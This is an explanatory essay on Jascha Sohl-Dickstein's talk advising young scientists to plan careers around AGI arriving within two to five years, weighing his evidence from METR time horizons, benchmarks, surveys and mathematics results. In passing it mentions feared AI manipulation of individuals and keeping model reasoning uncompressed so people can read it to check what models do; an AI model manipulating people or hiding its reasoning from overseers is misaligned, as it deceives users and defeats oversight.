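# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene"

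## The talk, its audience and the futures it describes

*Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days of the Anthropocene* (2025) is a talk by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a research scientist at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. He asks early-career scientists to choose their projects and jobs assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a few years away. AGI here means AI that does any intellectual task at least as well as the best humans. He gave the talk at Harvard and MIT in August 2025 and later versions in 2026.

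Sohl-Dickstein did his PhD at Berkeley with Bruno Olshausen and a postdoc at Stanford with Surya Ganguli. He is best known for originating diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn random noise into pictures by reversing a gradual process of corruption. Before joining Anthropic, he worked at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, according to DeepTech深科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* ("If AGI arrives within three years, is a PhD still worth doing?", 2026). He is therefore one of the academics who left for industry, and Anthropic is building the technology he forecasts. He is fairly open about this, and said he was partly being selfish when he urged neuroscientists at MIT to study AI models.

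Sohl-Dickstein summarizes the talk in four points on the second slide of his posted deck: AI is transforming the world now, his listeners should take that seriously in their careers and research, they have "immense leverage" over how it turns out, and he has a few practical suggestions. By leverage he means how much one person's choice can change the long-run course of AI. If machines are about to outdo everyone at thinking, a young scientist's skills are losing their value. That is in some tension with his claim that the same scientist matters more now than they ever will again, which he bases on the view that we are early in an exponential process, where small choices have very large consequences.

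A conversation with a graduate student prompted the talk. The student said that AGI was about three years off, and later in the same conversation described a plan to finish the PhD in another two years, get a postdoc, then apply for faculty jobs. Sohl-Dickstein's complaint is that the student forgot about AGI when planning a life. As Sohl-Dickstein tells it, the student wasn't hedging, and had just never connected the two thoughts. Someone who puts the odds of AGI in three years at 60% might sensibly make the same plan to prepare for the other 40%.

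### The title

The first half of the title comes from *Advice for a Young Investigator*, by the Spanish neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. The book began as a speech that Cajal gave in December 1897 on joining Spain's academy of sciences, according to *Cien años después en investigación científica* (1999), an editorial in an Argentine medical journal. He published it that year as *Fundamentos racionales y condiciones técnicas de la Investigación biológica*, changed the title for the second edition in 1899 and added new material to the fourth in 1916. By 1935, the year after he died, it was in its seventh edition. Neely and Larry Swanson translated the fourth edition for MIT Press in 1999 and gave it its English name. Cajal wrote about the personality traits that suit a researcher and the social conditions that help science, and Penguin Random House, on its page for the book, praises his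 comic diagnoses of eccentric scientists. Sohl-Dickstein calls the book "very opinionated", which also describes his own talk. He heads his advice with the line that he has two to five years left to contribute intellectually.

The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch defined by human impact on the Earth, usually dated from about 1950. Geologists divide deep time by changes they can find in rock, and Sohl-Dickstein mentions two that humans are causing, a mass extinction and radioactive isotopes from nuclear tests. He suggests that humans may soon stop being the main intellects driving global change. If so, an epoch that began around 1950 could end within a century, whereas the Holocene, the epoch before it in this scheme, has lasted 11,700 years. He admitted at MIT that he chose this framing partly because he liked the title.

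By then geologists had rejected the Anthropocene as a formal epoch. Approval needed a 60% majority in the subcommission responsible for the most recent geological time. Of its 18 voting members, 12 voted against, four voted in favour and two abstained, according to IBB-CSIC, a botanical institute in Barcelona. On 20 March 2024 the International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) announced that it had approved the result. In a joint statement, the union and its stratigraphy commission added that the term would stay in use as a description of human impact. Sohl-Dickstein still spoke of a proposal in August 2025, but his point does not depend on formal recognition of the epoch, because it concerns who causes the change.

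One listener at MIT took the prospect of a short Anthropocene as good news and asked whether AI would reduce human damage to the environment. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that we would stop leaving a mark on the planet. In his account, the epoch could end while these changes continued, with someone or something else doing the thinking behind them.

### The versions

Sohl-Dickstein gave the Harvard seminar on 12 August 2025 and the MIT talk three days later, at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. The MIT talk was recorded, and its full transcript includes the audience's questions. It is the best record of what he thinks, because he asked people to interrupt whenever they disbelieved him, and they did. In September 2025 he posted the deck, which has 41 slides. The talk itself ends at slide 25. Slide 26 contains only the word "SCRAP", and the spare slides after it include his rubric for choosing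 research projects. At MIT he went through the rubric in full and said that he uses it himself, though someone who reads only the deck could think he had discarded it. On other spare slides he asks whether readers should do academic research at all, and what they would do differently if this were their last job.

Sohl-Dickstein (2026) then gave a half-hour version on 26 April 2026 in Rio de Janeiro, at a workshop of ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. He gave another version in June 2026 at a Stanford conference on physics and AI. 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) republished Tencent Technology's abridged Chinese transcript of the Stanford talk in *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026).

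The argument barely changed between August 2025 and June 2026, though his evidence and working habits did. At MIT he said that Claude made his plots, and at Stanford he said that he had more or less stopped writing code and seldom read it. He also added a warning against letting AI write the first draft of a paper, arguing that researchers find out what they think by writing. At MIT he had recommended AI for feedback on writing but had not mentioned drafts.

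### The futures he describes

Sohl-Dickstein is fairly confident about what AI will be able to do, but says he is far less sure what people will do with it. He tells his listeners to imagine that AI will be able to do anything they can do at a computer or in a paper notebook. He can also imagine universities keeping tenured professors for centuries. But if a professor's job is to come up with new ideas, and a machine will produce better ones on request, the job needs another justification.

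His most specific prediction about work is that AI will, for a while, let people in the top few percent of their field do so much more that the rewards for being excellent go "through the roof", and that demand for them will then fall to almost nothing. He expects AI to take over more and more tasks across many jobs in parallel, rather than one job at a time. At Stanford he described the same pattern for researchers, with scientists who manage teams of AI agents doing in a week what once took more than a career, until humans have nothing left to add. He put no dates on the boom or the collapse. The order matters a good deal for a young scientist, and the only reason he gave at MIT for expecting the boom first is that AI multiplies what a strong contributor can do. He said less about everyone else, though he accepted a listener's description of companies that no longer hire many junior engineers.

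Sohl-Dickstein thinks politics will determine what happens to people without jobs. At MIT, he described two terrible extremes. In one, everyone loses their job and nobody gives them any money. In the other, angry people put the AI scientists up against a wall. He hopes for some kind of universal income in between. A listener asked whether AI companies might fund one, and he thought not, because a company that gave away its money while its rivals kept theirs would soon stop being a leading AI company.

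He suggested instead a tax on the tokens, or word fragments, that a language model generates. The tax would exempt tokens used for the model's internal reasoning, because taxing them would give developers a reason to compress that reasoning, and people could then no longer read it to check what the model is doing. He thought Anthropic would support something like this but stressed that he couldn't speak for the company. The proposal is a sketch, with no rate or revenue estimate. The exemption would also let companies avoid the tax by shifting work into the untaxed reasoning, which he didn't discuss.

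Sohl-Dickstein expects people to design stimuli that particular individuals find extraordinarily addictive, and he wants laws against direct manipulation by anyone who can put content in front of a person. He thinks browsing the web directly will eventually become unsafe, and people will send an AI agent to do it for them. In education, he expects some students to cheat on all their homework with AI and learn nothing, while others use it as a personal tutor and do graduate-level mathematics research in junior high school. He thinks the gap between them will become huge, and more generally he calls massive increases in disparity the default result of releasing these systems.

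Sohl-Dickstein told the MIT audience that he worries a lot about what to teach his two children and has no good answer. He also said that he will have to find a source of self-worth other than research, as most people already do.

Sohl-Dickstein illustrates the good future with one picture, of a Dyson swarm, a hypothetical cloud of structures that orbit a star and collect much of its energy. He labels it as the epoch after the Anthropocene, and jokes that his listeners, retired to a villa there, will want to tell their grandchildren how they helped bring about the good outcome. The joke still describes a future in which humans have grandchildren, leisure and plenty of energy, and are apparently no longer doing the science.

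Sohl-Dickstein had written about much of this two years earlier, in a September 2023 blog post, *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, that listed his top fears. He worried that AI would manipulate people individually, put huge numbers of them out of work, run autonomous weapons, and make it possible to watch and control whole populations. He also feared that many social institutions would break down at once, that a small group would end up with most of the power, and that humans would stop steering their own society.

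The talk repeats the earlier post's concerns about manipulation and job loss almost unchanged, along with universal income as a remedy. The agent that browses on a person's behalf resembles the post's "protective filter", a model that rewrites text or images to keep the information and remove the manipulation. The scientists against the wall also have a precedent in the post, which warned that people might blame AI developers for social upheaval and attack them, and cited the Cultural Revolution and the Khmer Rouge.

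The MIT talk leaves out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It also leaves out the post's most original worry, that AI will make everyone so efficient at chasing proxy goals, such as winning votes, that the real goals behind them suffer. I don't take these omissions as a change of mind, since a careers talk doesn't need to list every risk. But Sohl-Dickstein's timeline did change. In 2023 he guessed that broadly human-level AI was more than 4 and less than 40 years away, so between 2027 and 2063. His later estimate of two to five years from August 2025 gives 2027 to 2030, which keeps the early end and brings the late end forward by more than three decades.

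In the 2023 post, Sohl-Dickstein also complained that most AI risk scenarios rest on elaborate verbal arguments without experimental validation, and that people who reason this way are probably making mistakes without noticing. One can apply the same standard to the talk. He supported his forecast of capabilities with charts and measurements, but offered little data for his account of the labour market and the classroom, which comes almost entirely from his answers to questions. He acknowledged the uncertainty, saying that the future will be weird in ways he isn't even thinking of.

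### Reception

The first documented reaction to the talk came before Sohl-Dickstein had given it. On 4 August 2025, after the Harvard announcement went out, someone emailed him only the words "What a bat-shit crazy abstract..." He showed the email on a slide and argued that the sender was treating AGI as outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people in a society consider acceptable to express. He said this window limits what people feel comfortable discussing and perhaps even thinking. He told the MIT audience that a main purpose of the talk might be to give them permission to take AGI seriously.

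To show that the window was moving, Sohl-Dickstein quoted former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, Barack Obama and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had all spoken of AGI or very powerful AI and kept their reputations. The quotations show what people can say in public, but they are weak evidence that AGI is close. Schmidt, for example, expected in 2025 that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year. Sohl-Dickstein said at the time that this was more aggressive than his own view, and in the Stanford transcript from Huxiu he says that AI has taken over many programming tasks but has not replaced programmers as a whole.

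He was right about the window, though, at least within his own field. Eight months after the email, he was an invited speaker at P-AGI's *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026), held at ICLR in Rio. Its organisers told participants to set aside whether AGI will happen and ask how to do research that stays relevant afterwards. They had picked people willing to accept that premise, so the invitation is weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general think, and weaker evidence of what other scientists think.

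There are few other written reactions. In October 2026 the Stanford version resurfaced on X, and several Chinese outlets covered it. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic研究员给年轻人的忠告*, a short undated item, led with his advice to stop trusting in stable careers. These pieces mostly summarise his views without disputing them. Audience members raised sharper objections, asking at MIT whether benchmarks measure anything useful and at Stanford why a machine that can do complicated research shouldn't also write it up. DeepTech did note that he never directly said in the Stanford talk whether a young person should do a PhD.

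## The case for AGI within two to five years, and how it has held up

On his slides, Sohl-Dickstein gives two to five years as the consensus in San Francisco's AI labs, not as a figure he calculated. He told the MIT audience that someone in those labs with a "really long timeline" expects AGI in a decade. He treats this agreement as evidence, and contrasts it with attitudes in biotech, where his wife works. Cancer rates are falling exponentially, but when people in that field are asked whether cancer will disappear, they list reasons why it will be much harder than the graph suggests. People at the leading AI labs, he said, see no obvious obstacle to AGI.

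People at AI labs know the technology best, but their agreement that AGI is coming soon is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect it soon are more likely to join a lab, and the labs benefit from that expectation. The charts and dated predictions in the talk are more useful because outsiders can check them.

### Computing power and the brain

Sohl-Dickstein compares the computation that goes into training an AI model with the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. He assumes that every synapse, or connection between neurons, does one arithmetic operation per millisecond, and arrives at about 10²⁷ operations. He didn't show the working, but round numbers reproduce it. Take 10¹⁵ synapses, each doing 1,000 operations a second, for 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years):

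10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10²⁷

In August 2025 that was slightly above the largest training run on his chart. The total depends heavily on the assumed rate. If an operation counts only when a synapse passes on a signal, about once a second, the total drops to 10²⁴, which AI developers passed years ago without producing AGI. Sohl-Dickstein said that brain-scale computing is not sufficient for intelligence and probably not necessary, but he thinks it makes human-level behaviour more plausible.

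A listener objected that the brain also benefits from evolution, so the sum should include the computation done in earlier lives. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the human genome compresses to 700 megabytes, of which a few hundred at most concern the development of the nervous system. He thinks people inherit some settings for learning, but each person has to do the learning again. The genome's size limits how much evolution could store, but it is not a measure of how much searching it took to find such good settings, and AI researchers have to do some of that searching too.

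Larger training runs brought no sudden leaps, at least in the period just before the talk. Five days after it, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* that developers had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's. He saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate, but no very large jumps. Reaching the brain's total is therefore unlikely to matter much by itself.

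### How long a task AI can finish

Sohl-Dickstein put more weight on a chart from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that estimates the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

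The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and stood at about an hour in March 2025. If that pace continued, the horizon after *m* months would be:

1 hour × 2^(*m*/7)

An eight-hour day is three doublings away. Those would take 21 months, until December 2026. Sohl-Dickstein said that AI would manage "a full day's work of intellectual labor" with 50% success in early 2027, and at a higher success rate perhaps in 2028.

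AI got there sooner. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months takes about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The seven-month trend would have produced a horizon of only about seven hours by then. The trend had already steepened when Sohl-Dickstein spoke, but he used the slower long-run average. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 210 days historically.

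The two measurements aren't fully comparable, because METR changed the tasks between them. By May 2026 it was warning that its older tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so it had to change them. An earlier change made little difference. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error.

Outside checks support the trend better than the exact figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in METR's human completion times, which arises because some people fail a task and some tasks have only an estimated time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If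 the same applied to the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon could really be 12 hours, which is still longer than a working day.

A tenfold increase in the horizon is also more impressive at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This made some of the earlier growth on the chart easy to achieve, but the growth since March 2025 started from an hour, above that two-to-30-minute range.

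The larger problem is the phrase "a full day's work". METR says that its task times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and that someone familiar with the work would be faster. The tasks are also self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. And a model still fails about half the tasks that are as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

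### Benchmarks and leaked questions

AI has also been passing human scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, faster and faster. Sohl-Dickstein said it took until 2015 to pass the human score on a benchmark released in 1998, but only until 2023 on one released in 2019. He had helped organise a large collaborative benchmark called BIG-bench, and people claimed superhuman performance on parts of it before he and his colleagues had published their paper. His most demanding example was GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs write, review and filter in a five-part process. By his account, models scored about as well as random guessing in 2023, and about two and a half years later they beat PhD students in the students' own fields.

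Such scores mean little if the questions have leaked into the training data. Models learn from text scraped from the internet, where benchmark questions circulate, so a model could repeat the answers. Sohl-Dickstein's slide on this point cites *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), which tested this idea with a new set of problems. Human annotators, working without AI, wrote problems in the same style and of the same difficulty as those in GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school maths problems that was public from 2021. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 passed this and the later checks.

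The researchers then checked that the new exam wasn't harder. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. So if a model did worse on the new problems, difficulty was probably not the reason.

Some models scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones, by up to 8 percentage points, and nearly every version in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, scored about the same on both exams. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old questions tended to drop further, which suggests that some had partly memorised them.

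This is good evidence against the claim that the best models were only reciting answers, though it covers only school arithmetic in 2024, which is easier than GPQA. Zhang and colleagues also found that leaked questions couldn't explain every drop in score. They suggest that developers may collect training data that resembles a test, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. A new test in the same style can't fully rule that out, because a model could be good at that style of question and not much else.

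Competition problems are a better test because they are new. A few weeks before the MIT talk, models from two organisations had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as did 72 human contestants. The models worked in ordinary language, without translating the problems into code for a proof checker. A listener pointed out that both had failed on the same problem, and Sohl-Dickstein had no explanation.

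### Benchmarks and useful work

Another listener at MIT asked whether models might do well on benchmarks without being much use. Sohl-Dickstein said this was hard to rule out entirely. His main arguments against it were "vibes" and that progress wasn't specific to any one benchmark. He thought it would be strange if an ability was crucial to the world but nobody could build a test for it, so he placed a high burden of proof on anyone who says something is missing but can't quantify it.

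Researchers have since measured some of this. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

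OpenAI has found a similar gap in its own work. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measured how its coding agents speed up its research and where they still fall short. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of research tasks that last two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 46% figure puts the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research tasks at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours.

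*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is far bigger. Naam, a writer, converts scores on a general index of AI capability into METR-style horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would be about 12 minutes. But METR's longest measured horizon in November was about the same length at only 50% success, and an 80% horizon is always shorter than a 50% one, so Naam's conversion probably overestimates horizons. His ratios for matched models, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, are smaller but still large.

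The listener's worry was justified, because models are much better at tidy, checkable tasks than at ordinary research work. Sohl-Dickstein could reply with his other argument, that whenever people have quantified something AI can't do, AI has soon learned to do it. The new measurements allow a fair test of that claim, which could prove false.

Reliability is a related difficulty. An audience member said that aircraft control systems have about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in the next hour, and imagined a pilot announcing a 98% chance of landing safely in San Francisco. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that predicting failures was very important. METR's chart provides little evidence about reliability at this level because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short.

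### Open problems in mathematics

The talk's boldest short-term prediction was that models would quite likely solve open theoretical problems in mathematics within about six months, by around February 2026. Sohl-Dickstein made it after talking with people at other labs. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved problem 728 from the list Paul Erdős left behind. The AI had worked more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt.

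That was a modest problem, but by autumn the results were far more substantial. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. Leaked answers can't explain these results, because no answers existed beforehand.

It is less clear how far this success carries over to other research. Developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding it whenever a computer confirms the answer. Newsroom America notes that this is harder where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

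### What AI researchers expected

Sohl-Dickstein also cited surveys that asked people who publish at the main AI conferences when they expected human-level AI. Speaking from memory at MIT, he said they gave it a 50% chance by about 2065 in the 2022 survey, and by about 2045 a year later. He overstated the change. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the surveys, reported 2060 and 2047, and his slide shows the correct drop of 13 years.

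Those dates are for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When Grace and colleagues asked when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions are close to equivalent, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. This makes the 13-year shift hard to interpret, though it does point towards earlier dates.

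Sohl-Dickstein guessed that a new survey in 2025 would give a date in the early 2030s. He said the organisers had stopped running the surveys, and suggested that someone in the audience run one, which would earn them citations. If his guess is right, the field as a whole still expects AGI a little later than the labs do.

### S-curves and robots

The growth shown in each of the talk's charts may level off. A listener pointed out that the start of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, as it did with COVID. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the growth must end. Nothing can expand faster than light, so the volume of space we can reach grows only with the cube of time, and an exponential eventually exceeds any cubic. He thinks the only question is whether growth slows before or after AI reaches human level, and that we are "very, very far from resource constraints". Energy, for example, would become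 a physical limit only at roughly 10,000 times what AI uses today.

Physical limits are the most distant ones, though. A shortage of money or chips could slow growth much earlier, as could research that gets harder with each step. We can use the data to check whether growth has slowed yet, but not to predict when it will, because early in an S-curve small differences in the measurements lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, as METR explains.

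AI progress has sped up so far. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the gain probably came from AI helping with the research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which also employs Sohl-Dickstein, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

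Other listeners doubted that the progress extended beyond the digital world. One brought up self-driving cars, and Sohl-Dickstein told him to go to San Francisco and ride in a Waymo. He said the cars were significantly safer than human drivers, and that Google kept them off highways out of extreme caution. Another listener said that a teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while the cars need millions of hours of data. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that AI training is much less data-efficient than human learning, but said this doesn't really matter if it works.

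He could have answered more simply that his forecast concerns intellectual work and doesn't depend on robots. If robots lag, a biologist may still have experiments to do by hand for years after AI has taken over the planning and analysis.

### What would count as AGI

Sohl-Dickstein considers the definition of AGI interesting but almost irrelevant, and uses the early history of flight to explain why. His slide lists machines that glided 100 metres in 1901 and 180 metres in 1902, then a powered machine that flew in a straight line for 59 seconds in 1903 before it crashed. In 1904 machines could circle and stay up for five minutes, and by 1905 a controlled flight lasted 38 minutes. People could have argued about which was the first real flying machine, but today nobody cares. He expects that AGI, too, will have arrived when its precise definition no longer seems to matter.

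The analogy works well in hindsight but is a poor basis for a dated forecast. If AGI is whatever ends the argument, a sceptic in 2030 can keep arguing, and Sohl-Dickstein can reply that we are still at the cusp. Flight was also a single ability that improved steadily, whereas AI's abilities are very uneven. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A machine that solves open mathematics problems but can't design a useful evaluation doesn't fit anywhere on the list from 1901 to 1905, and AI could stay at this stage for a while.

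### The record by December 2026

Sohl-Dickstein's two clearest dated predictions have come true. AI solved open mathematics problems within about six months, and it could complete day-long tasks before early 2027, at least of the kind METR measures. He also expected Claude to become much more capable within a year, and it did. His 2028 date for day-long tasks at a higher success rate is still open, as is his guess about the survey.

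The main forecast can't fail yet, because his window runs from August 2027 to August 2030. Some forecasters now expect a large part of it to come true near the start of that window. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which roughly means that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that they all now think this will likely happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, the one who expected it soonest gave it a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. They changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, so their forecast is not independent evidence.

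More direct evidence about research is mixed. In June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended task, it had chosen poorly which measures of success to focus on. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, well within Sohl-Dickstein's window, but the system it describes works under human supervision, and people at the company still choose which ideas to pursue.

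## How to choose a research project

Sohl-Dickstein's main rule for choosing a project is that it should take less time than the "characteristic timescale" of AI progress. If it takes longer, he thinks it's better to wait and do it with a newer foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model such as Claude). At MIT, he warned against working extremely hard for two years and barely keeping up with AI, on a project that would have taken someone who started two years later three days. He recommends targeted projects in fairly large collaborations because they finish sooner.

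Cutting two years to three days is a speed-up of about 243 times, or almost eight doublings in 24 months, which is one every three months. Sohl-Dickstein gave these numbers as an example and didn't base them on measurements. The doubling time they imply is much shorter than the seven months he took from METR. METR's figure is also for task length, and AI that completes tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily make a scientist twice as fast.

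In Sohl-Dickstein's example, someone who waits finishes three days after someone who starts at once, but has two years free for other work.

### When waiting pays

Astronomers solved a version of this problem in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999). They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so a large enough calculation finishes sooner if the astronomer waits and then buys a faster computer. For example, a 41-month calculation finishes about three months earlier if the astronomer waits a year before buying the computer and starting. The paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is correct.

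The same sum works for AI. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a project would take 24 months with today's AI, and that AI doubles a researcher's speed every seven months. Someone who waits *W* months, then starts with the best model available and keeps it to the end, will finish after this many months:

*W* + 24 / 2^(*W*/7)

A project started immediately finishes in 24 months. Waiting about 8.7 months gives the earliest finish, at 18.8 months including the wait. Waiting two years is worse than starting immediately, because the project then finishes after 26.2 months.

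With a seven-month doubling time, each month of delay initially shortens the work by roughly (ln 2)/7, or 10%. Waiting therefore saves time only if the project would otherwise take more than 7/ln 2 months, or about ten. Gottbrath and colleagues found a threshold of 26 months for computers in the same way. The threshold, which is the doubling time divided by ln 2, is also what mathematicians usually mean by the characteristic timescale of an exponential, so Sohl-Dickstein's rule is exactly right under these assumptions. With the three-month doubling in his own example, the threshold would be a little over four months, and almost every PhD project would exceed it.

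But the sum assumes that the researcher can't change tools midway. That was reasonable for an astronomer who could afford one computer, whereas a scientist can switch to a new AI model in an afternoon. If the researcher starts now and always uses the latest model, the work done by month *T*, counted in months of work at today's speed, is:

(7/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/7) − 1)

This reaches 24 after about 12.3 months, more than six months ahead of the person who waited. For someone who can keep upgrading, waiting never makes the project finish sooner, but it can reduce the time spent working. A researcher who waits 8.7 months and then upgrades throughout will finish 15.7 months from the start, after seven months of work.

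Waiting therefore makes sense only if the researcher has something better to do in the meantime, or if the project locks in its tools, as when a study must run the same model on every case to keep the results comparable. Waiting also assumes that progress will continue. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the calculation for scientific computing, adds that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. And if Sohl-Dickstein is right that people have two to five years left to contribute, someone who waits two years may find nothing left to do. His rule is therefore more useful as a reason to pick a different project than to postpone one.

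Sohl-Dickstein thinks the rule discourages open-ended exploration, a conclusion he calls "horrifying" but probably true. The calculation supports this conclusion less than he suggests, because an explorer who adopts each new model as it appears loses nothing by starting early. A better argument against slow exploration is that AI may make its results unnecessary before they arrive, but this argument depends entirely on the forecast.

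### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton observed that general methods that exploit computing power eventually work best. Sohl-Dickstein's example is image recognition. People at top universities spent whole careers hand-designing the features a program should look for in a picture. Then researchers scaled up data, computing power and models, and Sohl-Dickstein thinks none of that earlier work is relevant today.

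He concludes from this that researchers should avoid projects that scale alone will solve before they finish, and should work on things that become more useful as computing power and machine intelligence grow. He says that work that speeds up scaling itself is better still, "at least if you're optimizing for impact". Someone who shares his fears about job loss and manipulation may not want AI to arrive faster, however large the impact.

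The first piece of advice is hard to apply if AGI is close, since scale alone would then solve every intellectual problem within a few years. Without the words "before you even finish", it would rule out every project. With them, it leaves work that is useful soon or that changes what people and machines do later. Sohl-Dickstein's examples are mostly of the second kind: foundational datasets, experiments that are hard to repeat, algorithms that improve with scale, and questions or standard practices that later researchers take up.

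### The five questions

Sohl-Dickstein's project rubric consists of five questions, which he says are only partly about AGI.

Sohl-Dickstein starts with impact, and drops a project if the benefit would be small even if everything worked. The bigger the possible impact, the more carefully he wants people to ask whether it would be good or bad. He thinks small projects are fine if they belong to a larger plan, and that it is a mistake to attempt an ambitious one without breaking it into small steps. He also asks whether the result will still matter when the project ends.

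A project does well on Sohl-Dickstein's next criterion, the bitter lesson, if it would still matter once intelligence is, in the words of his slide, "too cheap to meter".

Sohl-Dickstein judges a project's opportunity cost by the time, effort and resources it would take, and by how much of the work could be reused if it failed. Being able to tell early whether the idea is any good counts strongly in a project's favour.

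Sohl-Dickstein then asks about comparative advantage, or why a particular researcher should be the one to do the project. Good answers include the right collaborators, special expertise, and access to computing power or experimental data. He is very suspicious of people who think their advantage is a new idea, because the idea is almost never new and execution nearly always makes the difference.

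The last question is about redundancy, which Sohl-Dickstein thinks people neglect most. If ten other groups are doing the same thing, the result will appear at about the same time without you, so he considers your time wasted even if you publish first. He takes "yeah, that sounds like a good idea" in response to a proposal as a sign of a terrible project. He makes a partial exception for companies, which sometimes have to do what their rivals do. His view is too harsh on replication, since a second group that independently gets the same answer gives more reason to believe it. Researchers should now also count AI as a competitor, at least in mathematics.

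Two invented projects show how to apply the questions. In one, a student spends two years hand-coding rules for a program that counts cells in microscope images. In the other, a marine biologist spends eight months recording the sounds of 40 coral reefs before a heatwave expected next summer.

| Question | Cell-counting program | Reef recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact | Saves some labs time, if they still need it in two years | Gives later researchers a baseline for measuring damage |
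| Bitter lesson | A general image model will probably do the job | Better models will get more out of the recordings |
| Opportunity cost | Two years, and the rules are useless for other tasks, but the first test takes a week | Eight months and a boat, but the recordings keep their value if the first analysis fails |
| Comparative advantage | The student programs well, as many people do | The biologist has permits and knows the divers |
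| Redundancy | Several labs are writing similar programs | Nobody else is recording these reefs |

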